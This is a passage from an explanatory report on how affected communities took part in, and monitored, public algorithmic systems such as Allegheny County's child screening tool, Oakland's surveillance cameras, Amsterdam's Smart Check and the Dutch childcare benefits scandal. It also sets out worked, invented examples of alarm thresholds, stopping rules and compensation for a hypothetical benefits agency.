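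| Power to approve or stop | Everything the agency has, including confidential material | Salaried staff and a lawyer | The agency can't start, renew or expand the system without consent |

Ceylan, a Dutch benefit recipient whose account appears in a doctoral thesis by Kersing (2026), wants citizens to see everything the municipality knows about them, including notes and files. That would help someone contest their own case, but an oversight panel also needs totals for each group.

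Someone has to gather and explain this material. In March 2026, the meeting papers of the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), a civilian body in California, included a staff memorandum on a proposed camera policy, a university law centre's recommendations on police drones, and a contract with the camera company Flock Safety. Volunteers without staff would have to find such documents themselves.

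Pay for advisers varies widely. Amsterdam pays members of its events advisory committee €300 for a four-hour meeting (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). The city's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) gives members of its welfare advisory council only an expense allowance, capped at the tax-free limit for volunteers. That limit was €2,100 a year in 2025, which an events adviser would earn in seven meetings. A larger fee might reduce a member's benefit, so paying recipients adequately may require an exemption from the benefit rules. In the United States, the Children's Bureau offers young people who have been through the child welfare system $250 for advising on its reviews of state services. If the hypothetical benefits agency paid its panel of 12 at the €300 rate, ten half-day meetings would cost €36,000 a year.

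Review boards often reserve their seats for specialists. Rotterdam's Algoritmeadviesraad, which advises the city on algorithms, consisted of four academic experts when it published its first annual report.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) mapped 131 projects in which affected people, their representatives or frontline staff had a documented way to influence an AI system. Participation was most common in defining the problem (85 projects) and in governance (72), while 33 involved people in deployment; a project can count under several stages. Mushkani classed 39 projects as community-led and 22 as participatory governance, but only six as participatory audits and three as co-governance.

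The map can't show what share of AI systems give affected people a role, because the searches were mainly in English and German and the definition excluded projects that consulted people without giving them influence. It also records an end date for only 29 projects, too few to show how long such roles usually last.

### Four cases compared

Pandey and Saxena (2026) studied the first three of these cases in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*. Amsterdam is a useful addition because its benefit recipients had a standing council and the city eventually ended the project.

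| Case | Who took part | When | What they asked for | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Courts, funders, service providers and advocacy groups; no record of scored families | Mostly before the 2016 launch | Whether the tool would collect or share new data; no published list of requests | Nothing that the county traces to a particular request |
| Detroit's Project Green Light | Civil rights groups and residents | After police had bought facial recognition in 2017 | An end to its use | The council extended the contract, then required a hearing and vote for new technology |
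| Oakland's surveillance ordinance | A commission of volunteers, and residents at hearings | Before the council voted on more cameras in 2025 | Rejection of the new camera policy | The council approved it with more safeguards |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | A council of benefit recipients and interest groups | From late 2021, before the live pilot | An end to the project | The city removed some variables, ran the pilot, then ended the project |

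### Allegheny County

When someone in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reports possible child abuse or neglect, the county's screening tool estimates the risk to each child in the household. Call screeners use the highest score to help decide whether to open an investigation. The model draws on 21 sources, including records of publicly funded mental health care, drug treatment and jail bookings. Critics object that using these records treats poverty as a sign of danger, because families who rely on public services leave more records.

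In its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says it held three early meetings with outside stakeholders and funders. It then held three open community meetings and invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union. The department says feedback influenced the project throughout, but the account gives no example of a resulting change. The tool cost $1,185,424 to develop, about a third of which paid for two independent evaluations. None of the four contracts was for community participation, though county staff may have done that work.

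At launch, the tool's AUC for predicting a foster care placement within two years was 0.70. The tool's designers found that screeners, without it, had turned away one in four of the children it would have rated as highest risk. The screeners had investigated 48% of the lowest-risk cases, and only 1% of those investigations led to a placement.

An independent study by Cheng and colleagues, which Pandey and Saxena cite, found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity in investigation rates between Black and white children. Staff reduced the disparity to 9% by using their own judgement.

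Allegheny County still uses its predictive risk tool to support screening decisions at its child maltreatment hotline. The county's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) credits the second version to an independent evaluation and the county's own commitment to improvement. The evaluators therefore had a documented effect on the tool, but the families it scored did not.

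The county later did more to involve families in Hello Baby, a programme for parents of newborns that uses a similar model. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Community Engagement* (2020) lists families who had used prevention services among those who gave feedback. It also claims that the project incorporated all input, which would be hard to do if any of the groups disagreed. The programme launched a council for parents in August 2023, according to freshspectrum.

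### Detroit

Project Green Light is a network of cameras at Detroit businesses that stream video to the police. In 2017 the police signed a contract for facial recognition without public input or city council approval, so opponents could only try to end the use of technology the police already had.

At a council meeting on 29 September 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty objected that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate said victims of crime wanted police to have every available tool, and the council extended the contract.

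In 2021, after opponents had organised for years, the council passed an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a vote before police deploy new surveillance technology. It exempts "exigent circumstances", which the police define and the council approves in closed session. Petty warned that repeated extensions could make the requirement ineffective.

Pandey and Saxena give no figures on the system's accuracy. At a public meeting in June 2020, James Craig, then the police chief, estimated that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if police relied on it alone, which their policy forbade.

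Some limits came from outside the council hearings. In 2019 the city's civilian police board restricted searches to still images and to investigations of violent crimes and home invasions. In 2024 the city settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested after a false match, and agreed that officers would not arrest anyone based on a facial recognition result alone.

### Oakland

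Oakland set up its Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016, after residents organised against a planned surveillance centre. A later ordinance bars the city from acquiring surveillance technology until the commission has reviewed it and the city council has approved it. The council must find that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil liberties will be protected. It must consider the commission's recommendation but can reject it.

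In October 2025, Oakland's privacy commission voted 4–2 against a new Flock camera policy that the police needed before they could add private camera feeds (Briefly, *Oakland privacy commission doesn't want Flock surveillance system expanded*). The following month, two commissioners resigned and one sued the police department (Briefly, *Oakland rejects $2 million contract with surveillance company*).

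The council approved the plan 7–1 in December (Local News Matters, *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network*, 2025). Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports that the $2.25 million proposal covered 290 licence plate cameras for two years and 40 new cameras that can pan and zoom. Councilmembers added stricter limits on sharing data with agencies outside the state and five independent audits.

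Police credited licence plate data with 98 arrests and the recovery of 32 vehicles and 29 guns since July 2024. They also pointed to a drop in homicides and carjackings, but homicides were falling in many US cities at the time, and these figures don't show what would have happened without the cameras.

The critics' fears about data sharing were realistic. In early 2026, police in nearby Mountain View found that a "nationwide" setting had let federal agencies search their Flock data. Another setting had let Californian agencies run about 600,000 unauthorised searches, according to papers from the Berkeley Police Accountability Board. The police chief switched off all 30 cameras, and the city council ended the contract. Oakland had already voted by then, but its five audits should check for the same problems.

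### Amsterdam

Amsterdam's Participation Council, with up to 15 members, advised the city on welfare. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021, and in March 2022 the council advised them to stop. According to the city's account, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), members objected to treating age as a sign of fraud and to using algorithms on citizens' data without democratic control. They also considered processing so much personal data disproportionate when, by their figure, only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

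The city removed age and some other variables, but continued the project. After the live pilot in 2023 showed bias, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project that November. The city council agreed in April 2024. The Pulitzer Center reports that the city had spent an estimated €535,000.

Accounts of the pilot's performance conflict. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly led to more investigations and was barely more likely to find real problems. Lighthouse's account is better documented because its journalists obtained detailed totals from the city, though the city could not reproduce some of its own figures.

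The recipients' advice led to the removal of variables, but it is less clear that the advice ended the project. The city continued for 20 months and stopped after its own test went badly. Groot Wassink said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed such bias. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, said possible discrimination was one reason members had opposed the pilot from the start.

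In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) cites an evaluation that found the council was not working properly, and there is no evidence that the city abolished it for opposing Smart Check. The city consulted organisations instead for about a year, until it set up a new council.

Welfare screening went back to caseworkers, whose decisions had also shown bias in the city's tests. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated. Monitoring should continue after a system ends, because people may be no safer under its replacement.

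### Do official records filter out refusal?

Pandey and Saxena explain such cases by what they call the "legibility trap". The political scientist James Scott used "legibility" for the way states simplify social life into standard records that officials can administer. Their argument has four steps:

1. An agency accounts for participation through records, such as attendance figures, coded comments and compliance reports.
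2. It fixes the categories for these records before anyone speaks, in tenders, review templates and report formats.
3. The input that would constrain the agency most does not fit. Someone who rejects the whole idea of scoring families has not answered a question about how to design the score.
4. The official record therefore keeps the comments that are easy to accommodate and loses the demand not to use the system, however sincere the staff are.

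The study draws on 22 documents, eight on Allegheny County and seven each on Detroit and Oakland. They include contracts, evaluations, police policies, ordinances and texts by community groups. Both researchers coded each document for who speaks, how it describes public input and official decisions, where community views appear, and what is missing. For example, Allegheny County describes engagement as a priority and counts its meetings, while Oakland's ordinance requires consultation before the council can act.

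Document analysis can show whom an agency credits and what it leaves out of its public account, but not what people said in a meeting or whether an official later changed their mind. The researchers resolved their coding disagreements by discussion and did not report how often they had agreed, which is common in interpretive research but makes the coding harder to check.

The argument fits Allegheny County best. None of the eight documents names affected families as participants or discusses the objection that the tool treats poverty as risk. But Pandey and Saxena stop quoting the county's account just before it mentions the open meetings. Families could have attended those meetings, so their absence from the documents doesn't prove that they took no part.

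The Detroit evidence is weaker because the documents include no official minutes of the 2020 council meeting. The researchers rely instead on a report by WDET, a local radio station, which can show what Petty and Tate said but not how the council recorded it.

Oakland is evidence against the strongest version of the argument, that the most constraining demands are missing from every official record. The commission's 4–2 vote was a formal, public refusal. Amsterdam's own account also reports that benefit recipients wanted the project stopped. Officials in both cities knew about the demand and went ahead anyway, so the obstacle was that opponents lacked the power to stop them, rather than that the records lacked a category for their demand.

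Pandey and Saxena call Oakland a "partial escape" that does not refute their theory. They cite a lawsuit alleging that the police and the city attorney withheld documents from the commission, and treat this as the trap reappearing elsewhere. But if both successes and failures can confirm a theory, it is hard to test. They do say that a co-design process would refute it if the process gave a community real control over a public AI system without any outside legal authority. Yet we would also expect to find no such case if communities simply lacked power.

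People in both Oakland and Amsterdam demanded that officials not use a system, and officials responded by changing how they would use it. Those changes may protect people, but presenting them as a response to feedback makes opposition to the system look like a suggestion for improving it.

### Legitimacy without power

Pandey and Saxena also argue that participation can do harm, because an agency that ignores people can still truthfully say it consulted them. The county's current description of its tool, *Allegheny County's Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, lists community engagement among the steps that preceded the tool's use. A reader could take this to mean that the families it scored had agreed to it.

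But staying away also has drawbacks. By taking part, the Amsterdam recipients got variables removed that might have disadvantaged people. They also kept the city from claiming general support, because the Participation Council had not approved the project, although the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had. The council stopped taking part after six months, which also withheld legitimacy from the project.

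A consultation is most likely to create false legitimacy when only the agency describes it. Whenever the agency mentions the consultation, it should have to state the community body's own conclusions.

After years of campaigning in Detroit, Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena treat this as evidence of a separate harm. Drawing on philosopher Kelly Oliver, they argue that people lose their sense of themselves as political agents when institutions repeatedly fail to respond. We can't tell from one organiser's statement whether she experienced this loss or the ordinary exhaustion of a long campaign, but the practical burden on participants is real either way.

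Oakland's commission had nine unpaid seats and no full-time staff to obtain documents from city departments. Two seats were already vacant in September 2025 (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, *Regular Meeting Agenda*, 2025), before the two resignations. Paid staff would reduce members' work, and a deadline for the agency's reply would spare them from raising the same issue every month.

The Oakland council heard 145 speakers before its vote on the cameras. Some feared that immigration authorities would use them, while a Vietnamese immigrant supported them as protection for immigrant-owned businesses. Written comments to the city were also divided, and one supporter wanted the cameras approved only with strict limits on data retention. Neither the commission nor the side with more speakers could represent everyone in this divided community.

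Choosing members by lottery avoids favouring the best-organised groups, but a small panel can leave out small groups entirely. If the invented agency draws 12 applicants at random, there is a 7% chance that the panel will include nobody from group A, which makes up a fifth of all applicants. For a group that makes up 2% of applicants, the chance is 78%. The agency could reserve seats for the groups with the highest rates of harm and draw the rest at random. Publishing minority views alongside the panel's decision would make it harder for officials to present whichever view suits them as the community's.

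### When participation changed a decision

Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's partial success to four conditions:

- the law provided for a binding refusal before any particular consultation began
- the reviewing body was independent of the agency it reviewed
- the agency had to justify the technology
- the agency had to account for its use every year

These four requirements are sensible, but one partial success can't show that all of them are necessary. The first also needs qualifying, because only the elected council can issue a binding refusal and the commission can only recommend one. The commission is independent of the police, but it is a city body whose members represent council districts and the mayor.

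The law required a review and a public vote, held in December 2025, which gave opponents a chance to win audits and limits on data sharing before the city signed. They could not stop the purchase once a majority of the council wanted it. Annual review continues, and the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2026) examined the police's latest report on licence plate cameras in June. The commission does not oppose all police surveillance tools, and in April its members backed a favourable recommendation for another one.

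In Detroit, by contrast, opponents had a much harder task because a contract had already been signed, and they made their most lasting gains through a new ordinance and a lawsuit.

Amsterdam's pilot also suggests that affected people gain influence if they help choose what a pilot measures, as well as commenting on the design. The city had said in advance that the pilot must show no unfair bias, it measured the results, and an elected official had to defend them in public. The recipients had no veto, but their objection was about something the city had agreed to test. If they had objected only to the distress of being scored, the pilot would have produced no figure to support them.

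The cases also suggest that communities can win narrow changes to a model more easily than they can get it rejected. An agency loses little by removing age from a model, but abandoning the model means giving up the expected savings and admitting a mistake. To have a real chance of rejecting a model, a community needs the power to do so before the agency has spent the money.

### Signs of a real role

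| What to check | Real role | Nominal role |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The body meets while the agency can still refuse or end the contract | It meets after the agency has committed itself |
| Membership | Affected people or a lottery choose the members | The agency chooses the members and can remove them |
| Information | The body can demand documents by a deadline | The agency decides what to present |
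| Response | The agency answers each request publicly, with reasons | The agency reports how many meetings it held |
| Refusal | The minutes record demands to stop and who rejected them | The record contains only suggestions for improvement |
| Effect | At least one decision went against the agency's original plan | Every change is one the agency already wanted |

Amsterdam's welfare council, which the city created in 2025, shows a mix of these signs. The city executive must give the council timely information, explicitly weigh its advice and provide staff who draft that advice according to members' wishes. But the executive also appoints the members and the chair, and may ignore advice that arrives late.

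Members of the old Participation Council can't join. The city says this gives other people a turn, but it also excludes those who opposed Smart Check. An amendment that October opened seats to people the executive judges to have relevant experience or expertise. The city aims for recipients or their organisations to hold at least six of up to 12 seats (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), though six would not be a majority if all 12 were filled. The council cannot stop a system, so the most informative test will be how the city responds the first time the council advises against one.

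## Acting on an alarm

Staff at the fictional benefits agency needlessly investigate members of group A at 1.98 times the rate for everyone else, far above the alarm threshold of 1.25. If the agency spent three months looking for the cause before acting, about 110 more people in group A would face a delay than if the group were needlessly investigated at the same rate as everyone else. The agency therefore has to limit the harm before it knows the cause.

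### The steps and who controls them

| Step (invented agency) | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the data | An analyst; the independent body can repeat the check | 3 working days after the alarm |
| Limit further harm | The head of service or the independent body | 5 working days, or the same day if a life, a home or custody of a child is at risk |
| Find the cause | A review team with at least one outside member | 30 days |
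| Decide whether to continue | The agency and the panel of applicants, jointly | 10 working days after the findings |
| Repair and test | The provider for the software, the agency for its procedures | Before any restart |
| Inform those affected | The agency, in wording the panel has checked | 10 working days after confirming the harm |
| Revise the criteria | The agency and the panel | 3 months |

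These time limits are judgements, because there is no standard timetable. Rao and colleagues describe best practice in monitoring deployed AI as nascent.

The analyst checks the data for duplicate records, changed definitions and people recorded in the wrong group. This check needs a short deadline because an agency can use doubts about data to postpone everything else. If the analyst hasn't finished in three days, the agency should treat the alarm as real. The agency should save the model, its inputs and its scores before changing anything, or nobody will be able to reconstruct what went wrong.

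Pausing should be easier than restarting. Either of two bodies can order a pause on its own, but a restart needs the panel's agreement, because an agency that loses savings while its system is off has a reason to switch it back on too soon.

Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, propose that hospitals have a standing team of a clinician, a data scientist, a statistician, a regulatory specialist, and a patient or community representative. The representative helps define what counts as unfair, but the clinician, statistician and regulatory specialist classify each alarm. This excludes the representative from classification, even though they are the team member most likely to notice that a problem labelled "technical" is hurting someone.

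### Separating the causes

The agency can start by splitting the disparity into parts. Group A has 2.97 times as many days of needless delay per applicant as everyone else. Apart from rounding, that figure is the product of three ratios:

2.97 = 1.71 × 1.15 × 1.5

Staff investigate group A 1.71 times as often as the other group, clear 1.15 times as large a share of those they investigate, and take 1.5 times as long over each needless case. The model influences the first two ratios but not the third. Even if a new model made needless investigations equally common in both groups, group A would still have 1.5 times as many days of delay. Group A's cases might take longer because of a shortage of interpreters or one slow office.

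| Possible cause | How to check | Would retraining fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data fault | Compare the original records with what the model received | No, the data feed needs repair |
| Drift | Compare predictions with outcomes before and after the change, by group | Often, once enough new outcomes exist |
| Changed policy | Match the date of the disparity to changes in rules or forms | Only if the model is out of date, not if the new rule does the harm |
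| Staff over-reliance | See whether staff accept wrong scores as readily as right ones | No |
| Selective override | Compare how often staff overrule the same score in each group | No |
| Wrong goal | Compare the predicted outcome with separate evidence of need or harm | No, unless the goal changes too |

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives a longer checklist for hospitals. Its supplement describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. The model's accuracy fell suddenly when the hospital changed its record-keeping software, because the new software recorded the same measurements slightly differently. Changing how the data entered the model solved the problem.

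A policy change can look like a change in the people a model assesses. When US health authorities introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while the recorded death rate fell. A hospital that retrained its model on those records would have fitted it to the new billing practices.

For over-reliance, Finlayson and colleagues recommend educating staff and monitoring how they use the system, but they also list recalibrating or retraining the model as the remedy. Changing the model may reduce the number of wrong scores, but staff who accept every score will still accept the remaining wrong ones.

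Selective override is harder to judge. Suppose staff are allowed to drop cases that the system has flagged, and among cases with the same scores, they drop 20% of those outside group A but only 5% of those in it. The model treats both groups alike, so the gap comes from the staff's decisions. But overrides can also narrow a gap, as they did in Allegheny County's child protection screening, so forbidding them could widen it.

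If a model is trained to predict the wrong thing, retraining it on the same target may not remove the harm. A US healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of how ill they were would have remained racially biased even if it had predicted costs perfectly.

A review has to examine more than the model's output. Kim and colleagues argue that an assessment should also cover how people designed, introduced and ran the system, and they interview everyone from managers to users to find this out.

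### What each response can cost

| Response | When it suits | Harm it may cause |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate | Scores are too high or low for a group | Errors may move to another group |
| Restrict use | The fault affects one group or one kind of case | That group loses any benefit from the system |
| Add human review | Reviewers have time and information the model lacks | Longer waits, and false reassurance if reviewers accept every score |
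| Suspend | Harm is serious, or nobody knows the cause | Everyone returns to the old process, which may be worse |
| Withdraw | The goal is wrong, or repairs have failed | Permanent loss of the benefits, and less attention to past harm |

The loss from switching off a system depends on what replaces it. The hypothetical random audit suggested that about 5% of all applications contain a problem. The next table compares the current system with 4,000 random checks and with no checks, on the assumption that this rate applies to both groups.

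| Invented figures, one year | Current system | Random checks | No checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless investigations, group A | 900 | 760 | 0 |
| Needless investigations, everyone else | 1,820 | 3,040 | 0 |
| Problems found | 1,280 | 200 | 0 |

Random checks would end the disparity and spare 140 people in group A, but they would needlessly delay 1,220 more people outside that group and miss 1,080 problems. Amsterdam faced a similar difficulty when it dropped its Smart Check model and returned to caseworkers whose decisions had also shown bias.

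A better first response may be to leave the model alone and change how people act on its scores. At the invented agency, the harm is late payment, so the agency could pay applicants on time while it investigates. It would then overpay some people whose applications turn out to contain a problem. It would have to recover that money gently, because harsh recovery can do far more damage than a late payment.

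Fosset and colleagues illustrate restricted use with a hypothetical sepsis model whose predictions become less accurate for patients aged 70 and over. The hospital automatically turns off alerts for those patients but keeps them on for everyone else throughout. It finds that a change in working routines had altered the timing of the data, so it recalibrates the model and tests it silently for seven days before restoring the alerts.

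Automatically pausing alerts for older patients is quicker and less disruptive than a full shutdown, but it protects them only if poor alerts are worse for them than none. The seven-day test is long enough to find a broken data feed, but too short to establish that the model works again for this group. If 15 patients over 70 develop sepsis that week and the model catches nine of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 84%.

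### Stopping rules fixed in advance

An organisation that defines failure only after seeing the results can always find a reason to carry on. Yousef and colleagues therefore advise laboratories to specify escalation thresholds and the role of human oversight before they use a system.

Many large clinical trials have a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians independent of the trial's sponsor. At planned points, the committee sees the results for each treatment, which the researchers running the trial usually do not. A written charter sets out how strong the evidence must be for the committee to recommend stopping. Committees often require very strong evidence to recommend stopping early because a treatment works, such as a result that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 trials, but accept weaker evidence of harm.

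The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats would prevent deaths among people who had survived a heart attack. In 1989 the researchers stopped giving two of the drugs after 56 of 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, so a committee that had monitored only heart rhythm would have judged them a success.

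The comparison with deployed systems breaks down in several places:

- A trial has a comparison group. A deployed system usually has none, so a rise in harm may have another cause.
- Trial participants agreed to take part and can leave. Benefit applicants can do neither.
- A drug stays the same during a trial, while a provider may update its software every month.
- Stopping a trial returns patients to standard care. An agency may have dismissed the staff who ran its old process.
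- A trial ends. A deployed system may run for decades, so its committee needs permanent funding.

In clinical trials, monitoring committees usually only make recommendations, and the sponsor decides. That works partly because ethics committees and regulators can intervene if the sponsor ignores a recommendation. A benefits agency may have no such check, so its independent body needs the power to order a pause.

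The invented agency could adopt these rules before launch:

- Pause investigations of group A if the yearly ratio passes 2, and consider a pause if the betting test against the 1.25 limit reaches 100.
- Review every case in which a wrongly delayed payment led to an eviction.
- Restart only after a test of the repair, with the agreement of the panel and the independent body.
- If nobody has found the cause within 90 days of a pause, keep the system off until someone does.

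Group A's ratio is 1.98, just below the first rule's threshold of 2. The betting test can still trigger a discussion of a pause, and the panel should ask whether the threshold was too high.

Fosset and colleagues match a hospital's response to the suspected problem. If staff may not have followed the agreed procedures, an audit of those procedures is enough. If a repaired model may no longer help patients, the hospital runs a trial in which wards start using it in random order. If a change in the disease's definition or treatment casts doubt on whether the model helps at all, the hospital pauses it until a full trial shows that it does. This approach sensibly avoids expensive trials for minor faults, though a small hospital would need partners to recruit enough patients for either kind of trial.

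### A hospital that paused its sepsis alerts

The University of Michigan's hospital paused its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported more alerts than they could manage, and Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee on clinical AI, said in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that these reports led to the pause.

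*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later checked whether the number of alerts had really risen. It counted at most one alert per patient per day in four health systems, including Michigan's.

| 24 hospitals combined | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
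| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts a day among 6,634 patients would have raised the share of patients with alerts only to 14%. The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker new patients, from COVID-19 cases that the model misclassified as sepsis, or from both.

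The two published accounts differ on this point, although Singh contributed to both. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious and say the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their figures can't confirm that explanation.

Pausing the alerts was reasonable whether or not they were correct, because overstretched nurses can't act on every alert and hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections. Patients with bacterial sepsis lost a possible warning, but the loss was probably small because the model had missed two-thirds of cases in the hospital's own validation. Neither publication measured this loss.

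The nurses' reports led to a decision within weeks, while the study appeared 19 months later. A simple daily count of patients with an alert could also have helped. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert reached 15% in the week that began 14 days after the first case. A rule that called for a review when the share reached one and a half times its normal level would have triggered that week, before Michigan's pause.

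### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or serious error in claiming childcare benefit. From 2013 it used a machine learning model to score applications for risk, and staff checked those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

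The model helped decide whom officials examined, but a separate policy made the consequences severe. Officials often demanded a whole year's benefit back because of a missing document or a small unpaid contribution, which left some families owing tens of thousands of euros. They also treated all clients of some childcare agencies as suspects. Retraining the model without nationality would have changed who faced these demands without making them less harsh.

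Officials had several chances to stop. In March 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, ruled against the administration in the case of a parent whose payments it had stopped. Days later Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the benefits service, advised in an internal memo that the service had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents in that group, but managers did not follow her advice. That August the National Ombudsman reported on about 230 families and also recommended compensation. The Council of State continued to accept the all-or-nothing repayment rule until October 2019. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

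Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of compensation. According to Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), about 69,600 parents had applied by the end of 2025, and the government had recognised 43,753 as victims. It is unclear from that total how many of them the model had selected. Victims receive at least €30,000. The formula includes compensation for financial damage, set at 25% of the amount they lost, and for distress, set at €500 for every half-year their problems lasted. The average award was about €40,400. According to government answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch Senate, the main scheme had paid out more than €1.7 billion by the end of 2025.

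Many parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses, such as a home or income. Palmen reported more than 20,000 such claims by June 2026 and expected about 26,000 (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). The committee that originally assessed these claims would have needed another ten to twenty years, so the government moved parents to two faster routes and aims to finish by the end of 2027.

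One of those routes is a foundation called SGH. It was settling about 300 claims a month and needed to reach at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). At 300 a month, it would settle about 4,500 more by the deadline. The operation will probably miss that deadline, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026). Palmen opposes a postponement and told parliament in October that a year's delay would cost about €200 million. The budget for the whole recovery operation is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

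Money cannot make up for some harm, such as when authorities removed children from some of the affected families. According to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026), parents learned in September 2026 that the government would not reassess all of those files for now, despite an earlier promise.

Officials and politicians may also have ignored warnings about the compensation scheme. The newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation although they were not victims. Its sources were seven people closely involved and internal emails and memos, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians had disregarded internal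 warnings, and that the errors delayed help for real victims.

If NRC's figure is right, almost half of the recognised victims qualified by mistake. Palmen calls NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. The disputed records show that officials sent a standard letter, but not whether or how a parent replied. She refuses to reopen the cases because that would bring back uncertainty and delay. Her reasons are humane, but her refusal means that nobody will establish the true number. Complete records of each decision, letter and reply would have made it much easier to tell who had been wronged.

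### Putting things right for individuals

Fixing a system helps future applicants. People it has already harmed need notice, a way to appeal, correction of past decisions and payment.

The agency should write to everyone who may have been affected, without waiting for complaints. The letter should explain what went wrong, what part the system played, what the agency is correcting and how to challenge its account. In the Dutch scheme, parents receive a form that explains what happened in each year. They also have a personal case handler, who apologises on the government's behalf to parents who are victims.

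**Appeal.** People need a reviewer who can see the whole file and hear their side. The Dutch scheme began with a quick check, then a fuller assessment that included the parent's own account. The second stage identified about 14,740 victims whom the first had missed, a third of the total. A quick check can speed up payment, but it should not be able to reject anyone permanently.

**Correction.** The agency should find out when the fault began and review every similar decision since then. It should also correct the data those decisions produced, such as debts, fraud markers and the outcome labels that will train the next model.

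**Payment.** The invented agency made 900 needless investigations in group A that year, 445 more than it would have made at everyone else's rate, but it can't tell which people were investigated because of the disparity. The simplest answer is to pay everyone it needlessly delayed, at a fixed daily rate. At €2 a day, the average payment would be €120 in group A and €80 elsewhere, and the total would be about €254,000 a year. Anyone who lost more, such as a tenant charged for late rent, could claim the difference.

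Appeals alone would not end the disparity. If 45 people in group A appealed and all of them won, the appeals would not help the other 855, and the system would select a similar number the next year. Most of those selected would have nothing to appeal, because the agency eventually cleared and paid them. Appeal reviewers also judge whether the decision in a single file was right, so they don't compare rates between groups.

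Settlements can make a pattern even harder to see. Nearly half of the 11,200 objections that the Dutch compensation scheme had closed by the end of 2025 ended without a formal decision, often because the parent and the government had reached an agreement. A settlement can get money to a family sooner, but it gives other families no ruling to rely on.

The hypothetical agency could record the reason for every successful appeal and every settlement and send it to the independent body. If three of these cases in a year had the same cause, the agency would have to review all similar cases, including those of people who never appealed.
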